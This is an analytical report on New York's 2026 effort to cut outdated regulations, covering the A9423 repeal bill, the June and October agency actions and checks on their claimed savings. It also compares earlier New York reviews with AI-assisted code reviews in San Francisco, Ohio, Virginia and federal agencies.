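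The original bill would have repealed section 3022 of the Education Law, under which the Board of Regents lists "subversive" organizations. This appears to be the same Red Scare law that requires the Regents to report on action against subversive teachers. Oddly, the shorter version removes a reference to section 3022 from another part of the Education Law but leaves the section itself in place. The reason is unclear. The sponsors may have wanted a bill that colleagues could check quickly, or someone may have raised concerns about particular repeals.

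The changes need checking because at least two of those that remain would probably alter what the law does, although BillTrack50's summary describes the original changes as "largely technical in nature". New York bills show the words they would delete in brackets, so anyone can compare the changes with the current statute by reading the amended text from the New York State Assembly.

Section 184 of the General Business Law restricts employment agencies that recruit household workers from other states. The bill would delete a sentence that defines "state" as "the forty-eight states on this continent" and the District of Columbia, but not Alaska. Alaska and Hawaii became states in 1959, and the Legislature seems to have left them out on purpose. The sentence refers to "the state of Alaska", so the Legislature almost certainly wrote it after Alaska had joined, and it last amended this subdivision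 in 1965. Deleting the definition would probably extend the restrictions to workers from Alaska and Hawaii, which is a change in the law's scope rather than a correction of an outdated number. The change may be reasonable, and it would affect very few people.

The other change could matter more. Section 75 of the Public Lands Law lets the state grant or lease underwater land to the owners of the adjacent shore. It forbids grants that would interfere with the rights of New York City or of the Hudson River Railroad Company and its successor. The bill would remove both protections. The railroad companies no longer exist, but the city does, and it would lose its protection too. The state still couldn't grant land that belongs to the city, and the city may have other legal defenses. Even so, a careful drafter would probably have deleted only the reference to the railroads.

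A model asked whether this provision is obsolete could reasonably have flagged it because of the railroads. Someone then had to decide which words to remove, and a person reading quickly could easily delete the city's rights along with the railroads'. It is unclear whether the wording came from MESA, the tool behind Bores's scan, or from a human drafter.

The bill doesn't appear to have passed either house. LegiList's *A 9423* lists it in an Assembly committee on March 19, 2026. Senator Fahy introduced a matching bill, the New York State Senate's *An act to repeal certain provisions of the general business law* (2026), on February 19. The Senate bill went back to committee with the same cuts on March 23, according to FastDemocracy's *S 9265*. The Legislature finished its regular session on June 4, Fox News reported. LegiPlex's *New York Assembly Bill A09423* still showed no vote in mid-June,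 but that listing is weak evidence because it also omits the March amendment.

Unpassed bills lapse when New York's two-year legislative term ends at the close of 2026. Unless the Legislature returns and passes A9423 in December, a member will have to reintroduce it in 2027. The new bill could put New York City back into section 75.

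## What has been changed and how much it saves

State agencies have made more progress than the Legislature, mainly because they can change their own forms and policies without a vote. Governor Hochul announced 50 actions at 22 agencies on June 15, 2026, and 75 more at 17 agencies on October 21. The total of 125 is not the number of regulations repealed. One action can cover several rules; the June repeal of 15 labor regulations, for example, seems to count as one.

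### What the two rounds contain

The June round was mostly about businesses and licensed workers. The change that affects the most people is a shorter renewal form for the more than 800,000 barbers, real estate agents, notaries, security guards and other New Yorkers with occupational licenses from the Department of State. Real Estate In-Depth reports that the department cut the information on the form by 67%, partly by merging background questions and no longer asking applicants to list their continuing education. The department is also working on a mobile-friendly online renewal service.

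Several June actions deal with construction. The state is dropping a $25,000 bond requirement for moving manufactured homes between 14 and 16 feet wide, and nursing homes can put less of their own money into building projects. Officials can also decide more quickly which affordable housing projects need a historic preservation review. A new application for licensed professionals, such as architects and engineers, should halve the time the state takes to certify their firms as minority- or women-owned. Newsday also reports that the state is ending a $100 application fee for using a commercial weighing or measuring device.

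The 15 labor regulations include the old permit for women working in restaurants after midnight, a rule that truck and bus operators' time sheets must measure 5¼ by 7½ inches, and 1970s standards that allowed waste to be buried or burned at the end of each day. The governor's announcement gave more detail about them than the Labor Department's formal notice, which listed only part numbers.

The October round has more changes for families and students. According to *New York advances 75 reforms covering college costs, child care* (2026), the state's child care agency is adding 18 fields of study, including nursing and business administration, to the fields it accepts for jobs such as group teacher and director. Approved educators who move to a new program will no longer need another check against the state's child abuse registry or a new medical statement. School-age programs in school buildings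 can follow the State Education Department's standards on boilers and water temperature instead of renovating to meet a second set. Young adults in foster care could agree to see their caseworkers by video.

October's changes also include bulk uploads of payroll records. It is unclear which payroll system this covers, but it is likely the one for contractors on public works. Since January 2026, these contractors have had to file payroll records online every 30 days, according to the law firm Campolo, Middleton & McCormick's *NYS Department of Labor Announces New Electronic Certified Payroll Submission Requirements*. The state can charge late filers up to $100 a day after a 14-day grace period. Construction Owners' *Webinar Navigating New York's New Electronic Certified Payroll Reporting* describes file errors that stopped contractors from submitting data automatically.

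If this is the system that October's action would improve, the state is partly fixing a burden it created less than a year earlier. Contractors would still benefit, but counting the whole improvement would overstate the savings from cutting old red tape.

### Done, proposed and planned

Like the June round, the October package combines completed administrative updates with planned rule changes. The table sorts eleven of the actions by their progress as of early December 2026. "Done" means the agency has already changed what it asks of people.

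| Action | Round | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter license renewal form | June | Done |
| Telehealth in assisted living | June | Done, through guidance |
| Lower equity share for nursing home construction | June | Done, through policy |
| Quicker screening of housing projects for historic preservation review | June | Done |
| Repeal of 15 labor regulations | June | Formally proposed; adoption unclear |
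| Simpler reporting by home care agencies and nursing homes | October | Formally proposed |
| More time to respond to Medicaid overpayment audits | October | Formally proposed |
| Late fee for community college residency forms | October | Planned; needs a rule making |
| Child care directors without a higher degree | October | Planned |
| Child care directors working across two sites | October | Planned |
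| Bulk payroll uploads | October | Unclear |

None of the four completed actions seems to have needed a formal rule making. The telehealth change required only a letter. On June 15, the day of Hochul's announcement, the New York State Department of Health's *Updated Telehealth Guidance for Adult Care Facilities* (2026) replaced a letter from October 2023. The old letter had ruled out telehealth for follow-up visits, as LeadingAge New York reported at the time. The new one allows telehealth follow-ups if the clinician decides that the patient doesn't need a hands-on examination. It also allows remote reassessments of residents whose health hasn't changed significantly.

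This looks like a real change for a resident who needs a follow-up, though Newsday describes it as clarifying the rules. The department kept the main safeguards. First assessments must still be in person, and telehealth is not allowed when a significant change in a resident's condition calls for diagnosis and treatment. If a resident asks for an in-person follow-up, the facility must accommodate the request and help with transportation if necessary.

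The formal proposals will take longer. LeadingAge New York reported in November that agencies had published proposed regulations from the second round for comment. If the 60-day comment periods began on or after October 21, the agencies can't adopt the regulations before late December.

The progress of the child care changes is less clear. Justia's copy of the state's regulations sets out the education and experience a director needs, so the agency will probably have to amend the regulation before it can drop the degree requirement for experienced educators.

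The community college change needed a statute first. It concerns the certificate of residence, a form for New York students who attend a community college outside their home area. In January 2026, Hochul proposed softening the penalty for filing the form late. In March, the State University's chancellor, John King (2026), asked the trustees for authority to start a rule making as soon as the budget passed, so that the new rules would be ready for the fall semester (*Regulatory Update for Certificate of Residency Applications for Community Colleges*). The Legislature then directed the trustees to set a schedule of late fees (Public.Law, *N.Y. Education Law Section 6305*).

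The university seems to have missed its target. In July, Onondaga Community College's *Certificate of Residence* page still listed double tuition as the penalty for filing late, with a deadline of September 23 for classes starting in August. In October the university was still updating its rules. It is unclear whether students who filed late in fall 2026 paid the old penalty or a late fee. Under the statute, the late fee will apply only to forms that arrive within the same semester, so a student who files after it ends may still face the full charge.

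Some June actions are hard to classify as completed or planned. For example, Newsday reported that the state had already eliminated the $100 weighing-device fee. But a $100 fee is slightly too large for SAPA's small-fee exemption unless it brings in very little, so if a regulation sets the fee, the agency probably needs a rule making to remove it. Lemondes's statement on the New York State Assembly site was more careful, referring to 50 regulations that New York "will eliminate or modify". But "regulations" is too narrow a term, because the actions include telehealth guidance, which isn't a regulation.

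### What came from the AI scan

It is unclear whether the AI scan contributed to any of the announced actions. Where the origin of an action is known, the idea did not come from the scan.

Newsday reports that the 22 agencies recommended the June changes. City & State's *New York wants your help in its war against regulatory red tape* (2026) described candidates for change from the agencies' first review in February, and two of them, license renewals and the midnight work permit, match changes made in June. The early list also included pandemic-era rules. The vaccine mandate for staff at state mental health facilities, which Lemondes said the state might rescind, may have been one of them.

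Other ideas came from interest groups or the governor. LeadingAge New York credits its advocacy for the telehealth change. The college late fee came from Hochul's January policy agenda. The plan to shorten training for nursing home administrators may also be older than it looks, because LeadingAge New York was already commenting on proposed rules for these administrators in February.

The public had more influence on the October round, as Hochul had said in June it would, but it is unclear which of the round's actions began as public suggestions.

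Executive Order 61 came too late to produce the June actions, but it could have led to some of the October ones. The second announcement came fifteen weeks after the order, which is long enough to identify a rule and draft a proposal. The order did not lead to the change in the college late fee, and some October actions may also have come from candidates left over from the agencies' first review.

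The scan's clearest known use was on reports that government agencies are required to write. October's simpler reporting for nursing homes and home care agencies involves reports that those providers send to the state. A scan could have found these requirements too, but neither RegLab nor the governor's office has described using it for that.

The scan's results might not show up yet because ending a report that a statute requires takes a bill, and the Legislature had finished its regular session before Hochul signed the order. Bills based on the scan may not appear until 2027, so it is too early to call the scan a failure. There is also no basis for crediting it with the savings announced so far.

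Anyone running a similar review should record who or what first suggested each change, and when. Sometimes the credit will be shared. If an agency suggests dropping one fax requirement and a scan then finds forty more, the agency had the idea and the scan found most of the cases. The source of a change is very hard to reconstruct a year later, when people may remember it differently.

### How to estimate the savings from one action

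The usual way to estimate the savings from simpler paperwork is to multiply four numbers:

people affected × filings per person per year × hours saved per filing × value of an hour

The first three give the hours saved each year, and the fourth converts them into money. License renewals are a good example to try because we have figures for the number of license holders (over 800,000) and the reduction in information on the form (67%). Real Estate In-Depth doesn't give the time saved per renewal, so the calculation needs some assumptions.

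Suppose people renew a license every three years on average, which means about 267,000 renewals a year. Suppose also that the time needed falls by 67%, the same as the information required, and that an hour is worth $30. The value of the time saved then depends on how long the old form took.

| Time for old form | Time saved per renewal | Hours saved per year | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 44,000 | $1.3 million |
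| 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 89,000 | $2.7 million |
| 60 minutes | 40 minutes | 178,000 | $5.3 million |

Even the highest of these figures is less than a fifth of the million hours the governor's office estimated for the whole June round. To save a million hours a year on its own, the new form would have to save each applicant 3 hours and 45 minutes, which is implausible for a license renewal.

The time saved could be more or less than 67%. Applicants still have to find the form, check it and pay, and having fewer questions doesn't make any of that quicker. But looking up old continuing education courses may have been the slowest part.

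Counting every license holder every year is an easy way to overstate the savings. At 20 minutes each, 800,000 people would save 267,000 hours, three times the figure in the middle row. People who hold two licenses cause a smaller problem, because a real estate agent who is also a notary saves time on two forms but is one person.

The value of an hour is also debatable. A security guard who renews a license on a day off loses no wages, while a salon owner who does it at work might lose a customer. One average value is good enough for a rough total, but the state should also publish the hours so that readers can apply a different value.

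This formula leaves out the cost of waiting, which may be larger than the cost of paperwork. Faster certification of a minority- or women-owned firm saves the owner little time on forms, but it could let the firm compete for a state contract it would otherwise have missed. If a housing project starts a month earlier, the developer saves a month of interest and tenants can move in sooner. These benefits need a separate estimate based on how long people actually wait.

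The formula also leaves out what a change costs the state, such as the expense of building the Department of State's new online renewal service.

### Do the official totals add up?

The governor's office estimated that the June actions would save over 1 million hours and affect more than 1.5 million people, or about 40 minutes per person. In October it estimated that both rounds together could save 5 million hours a year and affect more than 2.5 million people, or about two hours per person.

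An average saving of forty minutes per person seems plausible. License holders make up over half of the 1.5 million people. If they save 89,000 hours a year, as in the middle row of the table, the other 700,000 people would have to save about 1.3 hours each to reach that average. Some could save much more, such as medical staff who no longer have to fill out duplicate forms for Medicaid patients.

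The October total is harder to explain, because the hours grew about fivefold from June while the number of people grew by only two-thirds. Subtracting June's figures leaves about 4 million hours and 1 million people for the second round, or four hours per person. This is approximate, because the June figures are minimums and the second round may help some of the same people as the first.

One possible explanation is that the second round deals with more frequent filings. A business that files payroll records every month and saves an hour each time would save 12 hours a year, far more than a barber would save from a shorter renewal form. But it would take about 333,000 such businesses to save 4 million hours, and probably far fewer contractors work on public projects. Several other changes would have to save a lot of time too.

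The two totals may also cover different periods. The October estimate is per year, but Real Estate In-Depth doesn't say whether June's million hours are annual. If they cover only a few months or a single round of filings, one total can't meaningfully be subtracted from the other. The governor's office may also have raised its estimate for the June actions after a closer review.

Real Estate In-Depth and Newsday report the June totals without explaining how the office calculated them. The detailed plan the state published with the October round is the first place to look for a method. To check the total, it is most useful to start with the actions that save the most hours. A few of them probably account for most of the 5 million, so an error in one would affect the total more than errors in many smaller ones.

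The dollar savings are also puzzling, because both announcements put them at "tens of millions of dollars" even though the hours saved rose from 1 million in June to 5 million in October. The office might have converted hours into dollars in June, when a million hours at $30 an hour would be worth $30 million. But at that rate, October's 5 million hours would be worth $150 million, and even at $20 an hour they would be worth $100 million.

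The dollar figure is therefore more likely a separate estimate of fees and compliance costs, which is how Real Estate In-Depth describes the June figure. Adding the value of the hours might be reasonable, but only if the compliance costs don't already include the wages of people who fill out forms.

Some of the dollar savings are also costs to someone else. When the state drops a $100 application fee, it loses the $100 that the applicant saves. The college late fee is similar. If a student files a valid certificate, the college can bill the student's home county for part of the cost, and the new statute requires a way to do this when the certificate is late. A student who avoids a $5,000 charge may therefore leave the county with a bill. That seems fair, since the county would have paid if the certificate had been on time, but New Yorkers as a whole save much less than $5,000.

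Dropping the $25,000 bond requirement for moving manufactured homes saves a mover much less than $25,000, because a mover normally pays a company a small percentage of the bond's value to guarantee the full amount. If the premium is 2%, the saving is $500.

Nursing homes also save less than it appears. The state used to expect them to contribute 25% of the cost of a construction project, and LeadingAge New York reports that it now expects 10%. On a $20 million project, the home's contribution falls from $5 million to $2 million. But the project still costs $20 million, so the home presumably has to borrow the other $3 million and pay interest on it. The $3 million is therefore not a saving, though the change may make a badly needed renovation possible.

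### Unused rules and live requirements

Repealing a rule can't save much if nobody was following it. In the notice reproduced by Public Personnel Law, the Labor Department said it "does not and cannot use" the regulations it proposed to repeal. If so, no restaurant was still applying for the midnight work permit, and no trucking company was still measuring its time sheets to comply.

These repeals save a little time. An employer who comes across an old rule might spend an hour finding out whether it still applies, or pay a lawyer to do so. Removing such rules also makes the rest of the code easier to trust. But these benefits are far too small to account for a million hours of savings.

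The estimate of up to 1 million hours saved covers all 50 actions, but an article by NFIB, the small-business lobby, seems to say that the repeal of 15 labor regulations alone "is projected to save New Yorkers" that much time. This is probably careless wording. Taken literally, it would mean that 500,000 businesses each spent two hours a year on rules that the department couldn't use.

Large savings have to come from easing requirements that people currently spend time or money to meet. Some of these requirements also protect people, so easing them carries a risk. A shorter license form is close to ideal because it saves time for hundreds of thousands of people and gives up very little. The Department of State loses an easy way to see whether applicants took their continuing education courses, but it could ask a random sample of them for proof.

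The child care changes involve harder choices. Under the October plan, an educator who changes jobs won't need another check of the child abuse registry, although everyone must still renew their background check every five years. This should help centers fill jobs faster. But if a report of abuse by an educator enters the registry a year after their last check, a new employer might not learn of it for another four years, unless the state has another way to pass it on. The state should make sure it has one before it drops the extra check.

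Letting one director run two sites carries a smaller risk. Each site still needs enough staff for the number of children, but the director will be at each one less often. School-age programs can already share a director, so the agency could compare inspection results at sites that do and sites that don't before extending the rule to programs for younger children.

The October plan keeps the required staffing ratios, but a separate state law could loosen them. New York Focus' *New State Law Could Unlock Thousands of Child Care Seats* (2026) reports that opponents expect more accidents and injuries if the same number of staff supervise more children. They also argue that the real problem is low wages. Supporters reply that looser ratios would match national norms and help providers with very thin profit margins. As of May, the child care agency had not said whether it would update its regulations.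 If it does, parents may struggle to tell that law's effects from those of the October changes.

It helps to judge each of these actions by how many people complied with the requirement in the past year and what compliance cost them. If nobody complied, the saving is close to zero. If many people did, the agency should be able to explain what the requirement was protecting and what will protect it now. The number of rules repealed doesn't measure compliance or its cost, and it may mislead because unused rules are the easiest to repeal in bulk.

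### How businesses, towns and lawyers responded

Business groups were pleased with the June round but wanted more. NFIB said it would monitor the program and expected further actions later in the year. The October round met that expectation, at least in the number of actions. The Long Island Association, a business group, told Newsday that a more efficient government helps employers invest and create jobs. The Long Island Board of Realtors asked for more details about license renewals and manufactured homes. A letter from Hochul gave some details on renewals, including the 67% figure.

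There is little evidence yet of how much the changes have affected a typical small business. Newsday cites an NFIB survey in which 10% of small businesses nationwide, a substantial minority, named regulation as their single most important problem. The survey suggests that even a very successful review would not address most owners' main worry.

The New York Association of Towns, at whose February conference Hochul announced EXPRESS NY, backed the order but also wants more modern rules on public notices. The administration doesn't seem to have responded to that request. Orrick's account of the order covers obsolete ways of submitting documents to the state, but not how towns notify their residents. Where a statute sets the notice rules, changing them will require a bill anyway.

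Macris and Oberfield, of the law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King, were more doubtful. In the title of their July article, they ask whether the reforms will bring "substantial shifts in consumer experience", and they conclude that time will tell whether the changes last. The administration has not replied to them directly. Its estimate of 5 million hours would be a strong answer if it holds up, but it was made in advance and can't settle what people will experience.

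It is reasonable to doubt that the changes will last, and whether they do probably depends on how each agency made them. The Health Department replaced its telehealth guidance with a single letter. Changes like this took effect fastest, but a future commissioner could reverse the letter as easily as it was issued. Bringing back a repealed regulation would take a new rule making.

It should be easier to find out how the changes have affected people. The Department of State could time a few hundred license renewals and compare the results with times for the old form, if it still has those records. Colleges could count how many students pay a late fee and how many still pay double. Neither would cost much, and the findings would be more convincing than another estimate.

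## Earlier reviews in New York and AI-assisted reviews elsewhere

New York governors had ordered reviews of existing regulations at least three times before Executive Order 61, and the State Senate ran its own review in 2013 and 2014. None of these used AI. Other governments have since tried AI-assisted reviews, and their experience gives some idea of what an AI scan adds and where reviews tend to stall afterward.

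### New York's reviews from 1988 to 2014

Governor Mario Cuomo's Executive Order 108, signed in January 1988, set up working groups on subjects that several agencies regulate. Each group had to include consumers and the industry concerned, list and review the existing rules, and deliver a final report by the end of November 1989. Cuomo replaced the order with a new version in October 1993. Both texts are in New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Executive order no. 108*. According to the 1993 version, which gives no numbers, the reviews had led to the repeal or revision of rules on food processing, trucking, occupational licensing and child day care, and of some requirements for local governments.

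Licensing and child care are also prominent in the 2026 changes. Agencies have written many rules since 1993, so this doesn't prove that the first review failed, but a single review evidently doesn't keep the rules on a subject in good order for long.

Governor George Pataki was more concerned with new rules. He declared a moratorium on them in his first week in office, in January 1995, according to the order on Justia. That November, his *Executive order no. 20* (New York Codes, Rules and Regulations) created the post of state director of regulatory reform. The state's previous review office was due to expire a month later, according to a court decision on Leagle. In 1999 Pataki's reform office reported that the number of new regulations had fallen by half since the office was created (Business Council of New York State, 1999). The office was judging its own work, and fewer new rules would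 slow the growth of the code without removing anything from it.

Governor David Paterson's Executive Order 25, issued in August 2009, was much closer to the present review. Its purpose was to eliminate onerous or outdated regulations, and the Business Council of New York State welcomed it. Riverkeeper, an environmental group, objected that a few political appointees would control the results and that the environmental agency didn't have to consider whether any of its rules were too weak. The second objection would also apply to Executive Order 61, since under the instructions Orrick describes, agencies are asked to identify rules to cut or ease but not rules to strengthen.

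Governor Andrew Cuomo, who took office in 2011, revoked Paterson's order. By then every agency had taken public comments and finished its review, according to the revocation on Justia. Cuomo passed the recommendations to the SAGE Commission, a panel on government efficiency, but it is unclear how many recommendations led to a repeal. He also ended Pataki's order and moved the reform office's role to a unit of the budget division, according to another order on Justia.

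In June 2013, the Senate set out to find at least 1,000 rules to change (Little, 2014, *Cutting the red tape to create jobs*). Over 100 business owners, groups and individuals took part in nine forums held by the senators (Martins, 2014, *Senate Majority Coalition Issues Report on Regulatory Reform*), who published a list of 2,219 rules and practices in January 2014. A bill would have required Cuomo to repeal at least 1,000 regulations (Tri-State Transportation Campaign, 2014, *NY Senate Majority Coalition Looks to Roll Back Regulations*), but it doesn't appear to have become law.

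Some Democrats belonged to the coalition that ran the Senate when this list came out. One of them, David Valesky, helped issue the report (Valesky (2014), in *Senator Valesky Announces Report on Regulatory Reform*), although people often describe the list as the work of Senate Republicans.

### Do the promises fade?

State Senator Tom O'Mara, a Republican who also helped to release the 2014 report, fears that Governor Hochul's announcements will lead to little now that the election is over. In a column for the week of November 23, 2026, he called EXPRESS NY a useful start but "just the very tip of the iceberg", according to *O’Mara presses Hochul to keep cutting red tape after election* (2026). He argues that Andrew Cuomo also called for regulatory reform in 2014, received a long list of possible reforms from the Senate, and then failed to follow through.

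The record supports him in part. The best evidence is that the labor regulations being removed in the June 2026 round included waste standards from the 1970s, which had outlasted every earlier review. New York has also had an office that reviews agencies' rule making since 1984, according to the New York State Archives, but governors have renamed or moved it at least three times. That makes it hard to know whom to ask about what happened to a recommendation from 2010.

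Agencies changed rules after 1988 and completed their reviews after 2009, so the earlier efforts didn't simply fade after they were announced. They seem to have lacked the last stage, in which somebody turns each recommendation into a repeal and publishes the total. The Senate could also have done more itself in 2014, since some items on its list were statutes.

It's too early to apply the argument to Hochul. O'Mara's column appeared a month after the second round, when some of its proposed rules were still open for comment. By then the state had also gone beyond announcements by launching a new licensing system, which officials say has shortened renewal times. O'Mara also wants relief from the costs that the state imposes on local governments, but many of those come from statutes. He made a similar case in January 2019 in *The high cost of overregulation* (O'Mara, 2019), and a senator from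 the opposing party has little reason to say that a governor has done enough.

Someone could settle much of this simply by going through the 2,219 items on the 2014 list, which still exists, and marking each one as repealed, changed or still in force. That would measure how much followed from the last big effort and give the state a list of candidates that businesses have already explained.

### San Francisco's 528 reports

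San Francisco is the closest comparison with New York because it also used STARA to find mandated reports. The search covered nearly 16 million words of city codes and resolutions and found 528 reports that departments had to write, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (2025). The city attorney set aside 40 of them. Some were in the city charter or tied to a voter-approved measure, and the city had recently removed or was already revising others.

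The city attorney's staff went through the remaining 488 with the departments. They looked for reports that nobody produced any more, that could be part of another report, or that no longer served a useful purpose. In June 2025 they proposed the following:

| Proposal | Reports | Share of the 488 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 140 | 29% |
| Merge, make less frequent or align with other reporting | 34 | 7% |
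| Leave alone | 314 | 64% |

Almost two-thirds of the reports remained after the review, even though the departments that had to write them helped choose which to keep. If New York's agencies reach similar conclusions, most of the provisions the scan flagged will stay in force, but that wouldn't mean the scan had failed.

Some deletions were easy. Every other year, the director of public works had to report on zones for newspaper racks, but the city had removed all the racks by 2025. A provision over 80 years old required quarterly reports from the Redevelopment Agency, which already had newer reporting duties. *Stanford AI Tool Targets Government “Policy Sludge” in Reform Push* (Werner, 2025) quotes City Attorney David Chiu as saying that without the tool "it's likely a project we would never have undertaken".

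The legislation took much longer than the search. Chiu's office put all the changes into one 351-page ordinance, introduced in June 2025. It had grown to 362 pages when it reached the Board of Supervisors a year later. At a committee meeting on June 18, 2026, the board's clerk, Angela Calvillo, warned that the official summary left out some of the changes. She and a member of her staff had struggled to work out what parts of the ordinance did, according to Mission Local's *S.F. supervisors balk at 362-page city code rewrite* (2026). Supervisor Myrna Melgar used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to understand the text. The board postponed its vote from June 30 to July 14.

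The delay was useful. Mission Local (2026) reports that amendments restored several reporting requirements, including domestic violence data from the police and the district attorney. According to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2026), the city's human resources director will still have to report twice a year on sexual harassment complaints. The Office of Small Business will still have to report how many small firms win city contracts. None of these requirements is obsolete, unlike a report on newspaper racks, and the earlier consultation with departments had not protected them.

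Melgar had asked whether the city still needed to track whether women earn as much as men. On July 14 the supervisors took equal pay reports out of the ordinance, but this did not save the reports. According to the minutes, an earlier ordinance had already ended the requirement, so there was nothing left to delete.

The sharpest disagreement was over surveillance. The ordinance changed the city controller's audits of departments' use of surveillance technology from every year to at least once every five years. Supervisor Jackie Fielder argued that frequent audits are crucial to civil liberties. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Streamlining Reporting Requirements and Other Code Cleanup* shows that the audits also check whether departments have completed their own annual surveillance reports. Those reports continue, but a department that breaks the rules could now go several years before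 an outside check. This is a policy choice about oversight, and it's hard to see why it belonged in the same vote as the newspaper racks.

The supervisors passed the ordinance by 7 votes to 4 on July 14 and gave it final approval on July 21, thirteen months after its introduction. According to San Francisco Public Press, it ends about 140 reports, but the city attorney proposed the same number in June 2025, before the amendments, so this may not be the final count. The ordinance's title listed 111 subjects of reporting both when it was introduced and when it passed, though some of the subjects had changed. For example, the Shelter Monitoring Committee was removed and police staffing was added.

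Supervisor Shamann Walton complained that everyone except the public had been able to weigh in. Melgar agreed with most of the changes but voted no because of the process. Two ordinances would probably have worked better, one for reports on things that no longer exist and another for reports that somebody might miss. Calvillo now plans to send overly complex legislation back to the city attorney to be split up. New York's Legislature could face the same problem in 2027 if the governor's office turns the results of its scan into one large bill.

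STARA also helped San Francisco list its commissions for a task force that voters created in 2024. The supervisors voted in May 2026 to cut 43 commissions, according to SFist's *SF supervisors vote to cut 43 city commissions* (2026), and in July they put related charter changes on the November ballot. Advocates objected to losing bodies that serve vulnerable people, and the complete list of commissions didn't show which ones the city needed.

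### Ohio's regulatory code

Ohio started earliest, in 2020, when Lieutenant Governor Jon Husted's office began using RegExplorer, a tool from the consulting firm Deloitte, to search the state's regulations for outdated and duplicative sections. Axios' *Ohio uses AI to eliminate unnecessary words in state administrative code* (2024) reports that the tool found thousands of pages of rules for lottery games that nobody had played in decades, and repetition in the building and fire codes that made it hard to see where Ohio's rules differed from others. Husted (2025) describes agencies using the tool to flag text, which leaves the decision to them.

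Accounts of the results conflict. Hariri and Ho wrote that Ohio had "purported to eliminate 5M words", while Pioneer Institute's *Using AI to Reduce State Regulations* reports that the tool had so far flagged 2 million words and about 900 rules for review. The figures from state officials and agencies make more sense when sorted by what they measure:

| Figure | What it is |
|---|---|
| 17.4 million words | Size of the code in January 2023 |
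| 5 million words | A target for removal |
| 2.2 million words and 900 rules | Removed, according to Husted |
| Over 610,000 words | Cut from the building, mechanical and plumbing codes |
| $44 million and 58,000 hours | Savings projected over ten years for a 2021 bill |

The 5 million words were a goal, not a result. In January 2023, the administration proposed cutting a third of the code, according to WYSO's *Proposal would eliminate one-third of Ohio’s code for rules and regulations* (2023). In an interview about his priorities for 2025, Husted still said "I hope to get to 5 million words", according to the transcript in Gigafact's *I hope to get to 5 million words*.

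The 2.2 million words do seem to have been removed, not just flagged. The State of Ohio announced in a bulletin that the building board had adopted the shorter building, mechanical and plumbing codes, so at least those 610,000 words are gone. The rest of the total is based only on statements from Husted's office. The total also seems to have stopped growing, since the office gave 2.2 million for the end of 2023 and Husted gave the same figure about a year later.

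Even Ohio's removal of 2.2 million words may only have undone recent growth in its code. The Mercatus Center counted 15.2 million words in the code in 2018, which is 2.2 million fewer than the state's later figure. The two counts may use different methods, but a state that adds new rules as fast as it removes old ones will not get much closer to its target.

The projected savings come from a December 2021 announcement about a bill to modernize state laws, the Ohio House of Representatives' *Husted, Sen. Wilson and Rep. Hall Announce "Innovate the Code"* (2021), and are unrelated to these repeals. They are modest, since 58,000 hours over ten years is the work of about three full-time employees.

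Ohio also has a legal target, which New York lacks. Senate Bill 9, signed in 2022, gave 28 agencies until June 30, 2025 to cut their regulatory restrictions by 30%. All but two did so, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *Agencies Submit Third Year Regulatory Reduction Reports* (2025). The announcement doesn't mention AI. The tool may have helped agencies find things to cut, but the deadline and yearly progress reports to a legislative committee would have put pressure on them anyway. The published figures don't show how much each contributed.

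A target also rewards agencies for cutting whatever is easiest to count. Ohio's restrictions are roughly the places where a rule uses words such as "shall" or "must", so an agency could lower its count by rewording a sentence without removing a requirement. The Senate's version of a 2025 bill specified that, for agencies that had missed the deadline, replacing "shall" would count only if it also removed a requirement, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission. *S.B. 9 Historical Report for Fiscal Year 2023* (Dollenmayer, 2023) explains that the progress figures also come from the agencies' own reports. One of the two agencies that fell short in 2025 had failed to keep an accurate inventory.

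The counts vary a lot. The Mercatus Center found 246,852 restrictions in 2018, but The Buckeye Institute's *Ohio A Model for Regulatory Reform* (2023) cites a June 2022 state inventory of just over 155,000. Senate Bill 9 wasn't law yet, so much of the difference probably comes from who counted and what they included. More than 30,000 of the restrictions in the 2018 count were in the lottery rules. Deleting rules for discontinued lottery games would greatly reduce the state's total but save players and shops almost nothing.

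### Virginia and the documents outside the code

Virginia began an AI-assisted review of its whole regulatory code in 2025. The Pioneer Institute, a think tank that favors such reforms, reports that the state used AI to compare regulations with the statutes that authorize them, analyze their costs and benefits, and examine how other states regulate the same subjects. It is unclear how many rules Virginia has repealed as a result.

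The most useful finding for New York concerns incorporation by reference, in which a regulation makes another document binding without reprinting it. A rule that electrical work must comply with a certain edition of a private organization's standard, for example, can bring hundreds of pages of requirements into force. According to the Pioneer Institute, about 240,000 of Virginia's roughly 335,000 regulatory requirements are in such documents, so a scan of the code alone would cover fewer than three in ten.

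Many of these documents are under copyright, and businesses sometimes have to pay to read rules they must obey. A search of the code for costly requirements would miss this burden. The requirements are also harder to remove, because an agency can't edit somebody else's standard. It has to adopt a different edition, write exceptions, or stop referring to the document. Dropping the reference could remove thousands of requirements from the state's count at once, including some that prevent fires.

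Neither the governor's office nor RegLab has said whether New York's 18 million words include any incorporated documents. If all the words come from the code itself, the true volume of requirements could be several times larger. A scan could at least find the references, because a provision's text shows whether it requires compliance with a document published elsewhere. Someone would then have to obtain the documents, and perhaps the publishers' permission to search them.

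According to the Pioneer Institute, Virginia had already cut its requirements by about 27% and saved an estimated $1.2 billion a year through a manual review lasting several years before it adopted AI. That estimate is much larger than any made for an AI-assisted review. AI can make the search much faster, but Virginia's experience suggests that a state willing to put in the staff time can do without it.

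### The federal government

The Department of Health and Human Services had used AI to look for outdated or erroneous provisions in its regulations before the current wave of interest. In 2025, the Trump administration tasked the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), then led by Elon Musk, with streamlining rules across the regulatory agencies. Hariri and Ho cite reports that DOGE used AI to recommend revisions.

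As in New York, a repeal generally has to go through a formal rule making. There is little public evidence of how many of the recommendations got that far or how many rules the agencies repealed because of them. Hariri and Ho concluded from their tests of older models that AI could help with early research but was far too inaccurate to handle simplification from start to finish.

### The four cases side by side

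| | Text scanned | Who decided | What was legally removed | Effect on costs or services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | City codes and resolutions | Departments and city attorney proposed, supervisors voted | About 140 reports; final count unclear | No published measurement |
| Ohio | State regulations | Agencies, with review by a legislative committee | 2.2 million words, by the state's count | Projections only |
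| Virginia | State regulations and incorporated documents | State officials | Unclear for the AI review | Estimate for the earlier manual review only |
| Federal government | Agency regulations | Agencies, with recommendations from DOGE | Unclear | No published measurement |

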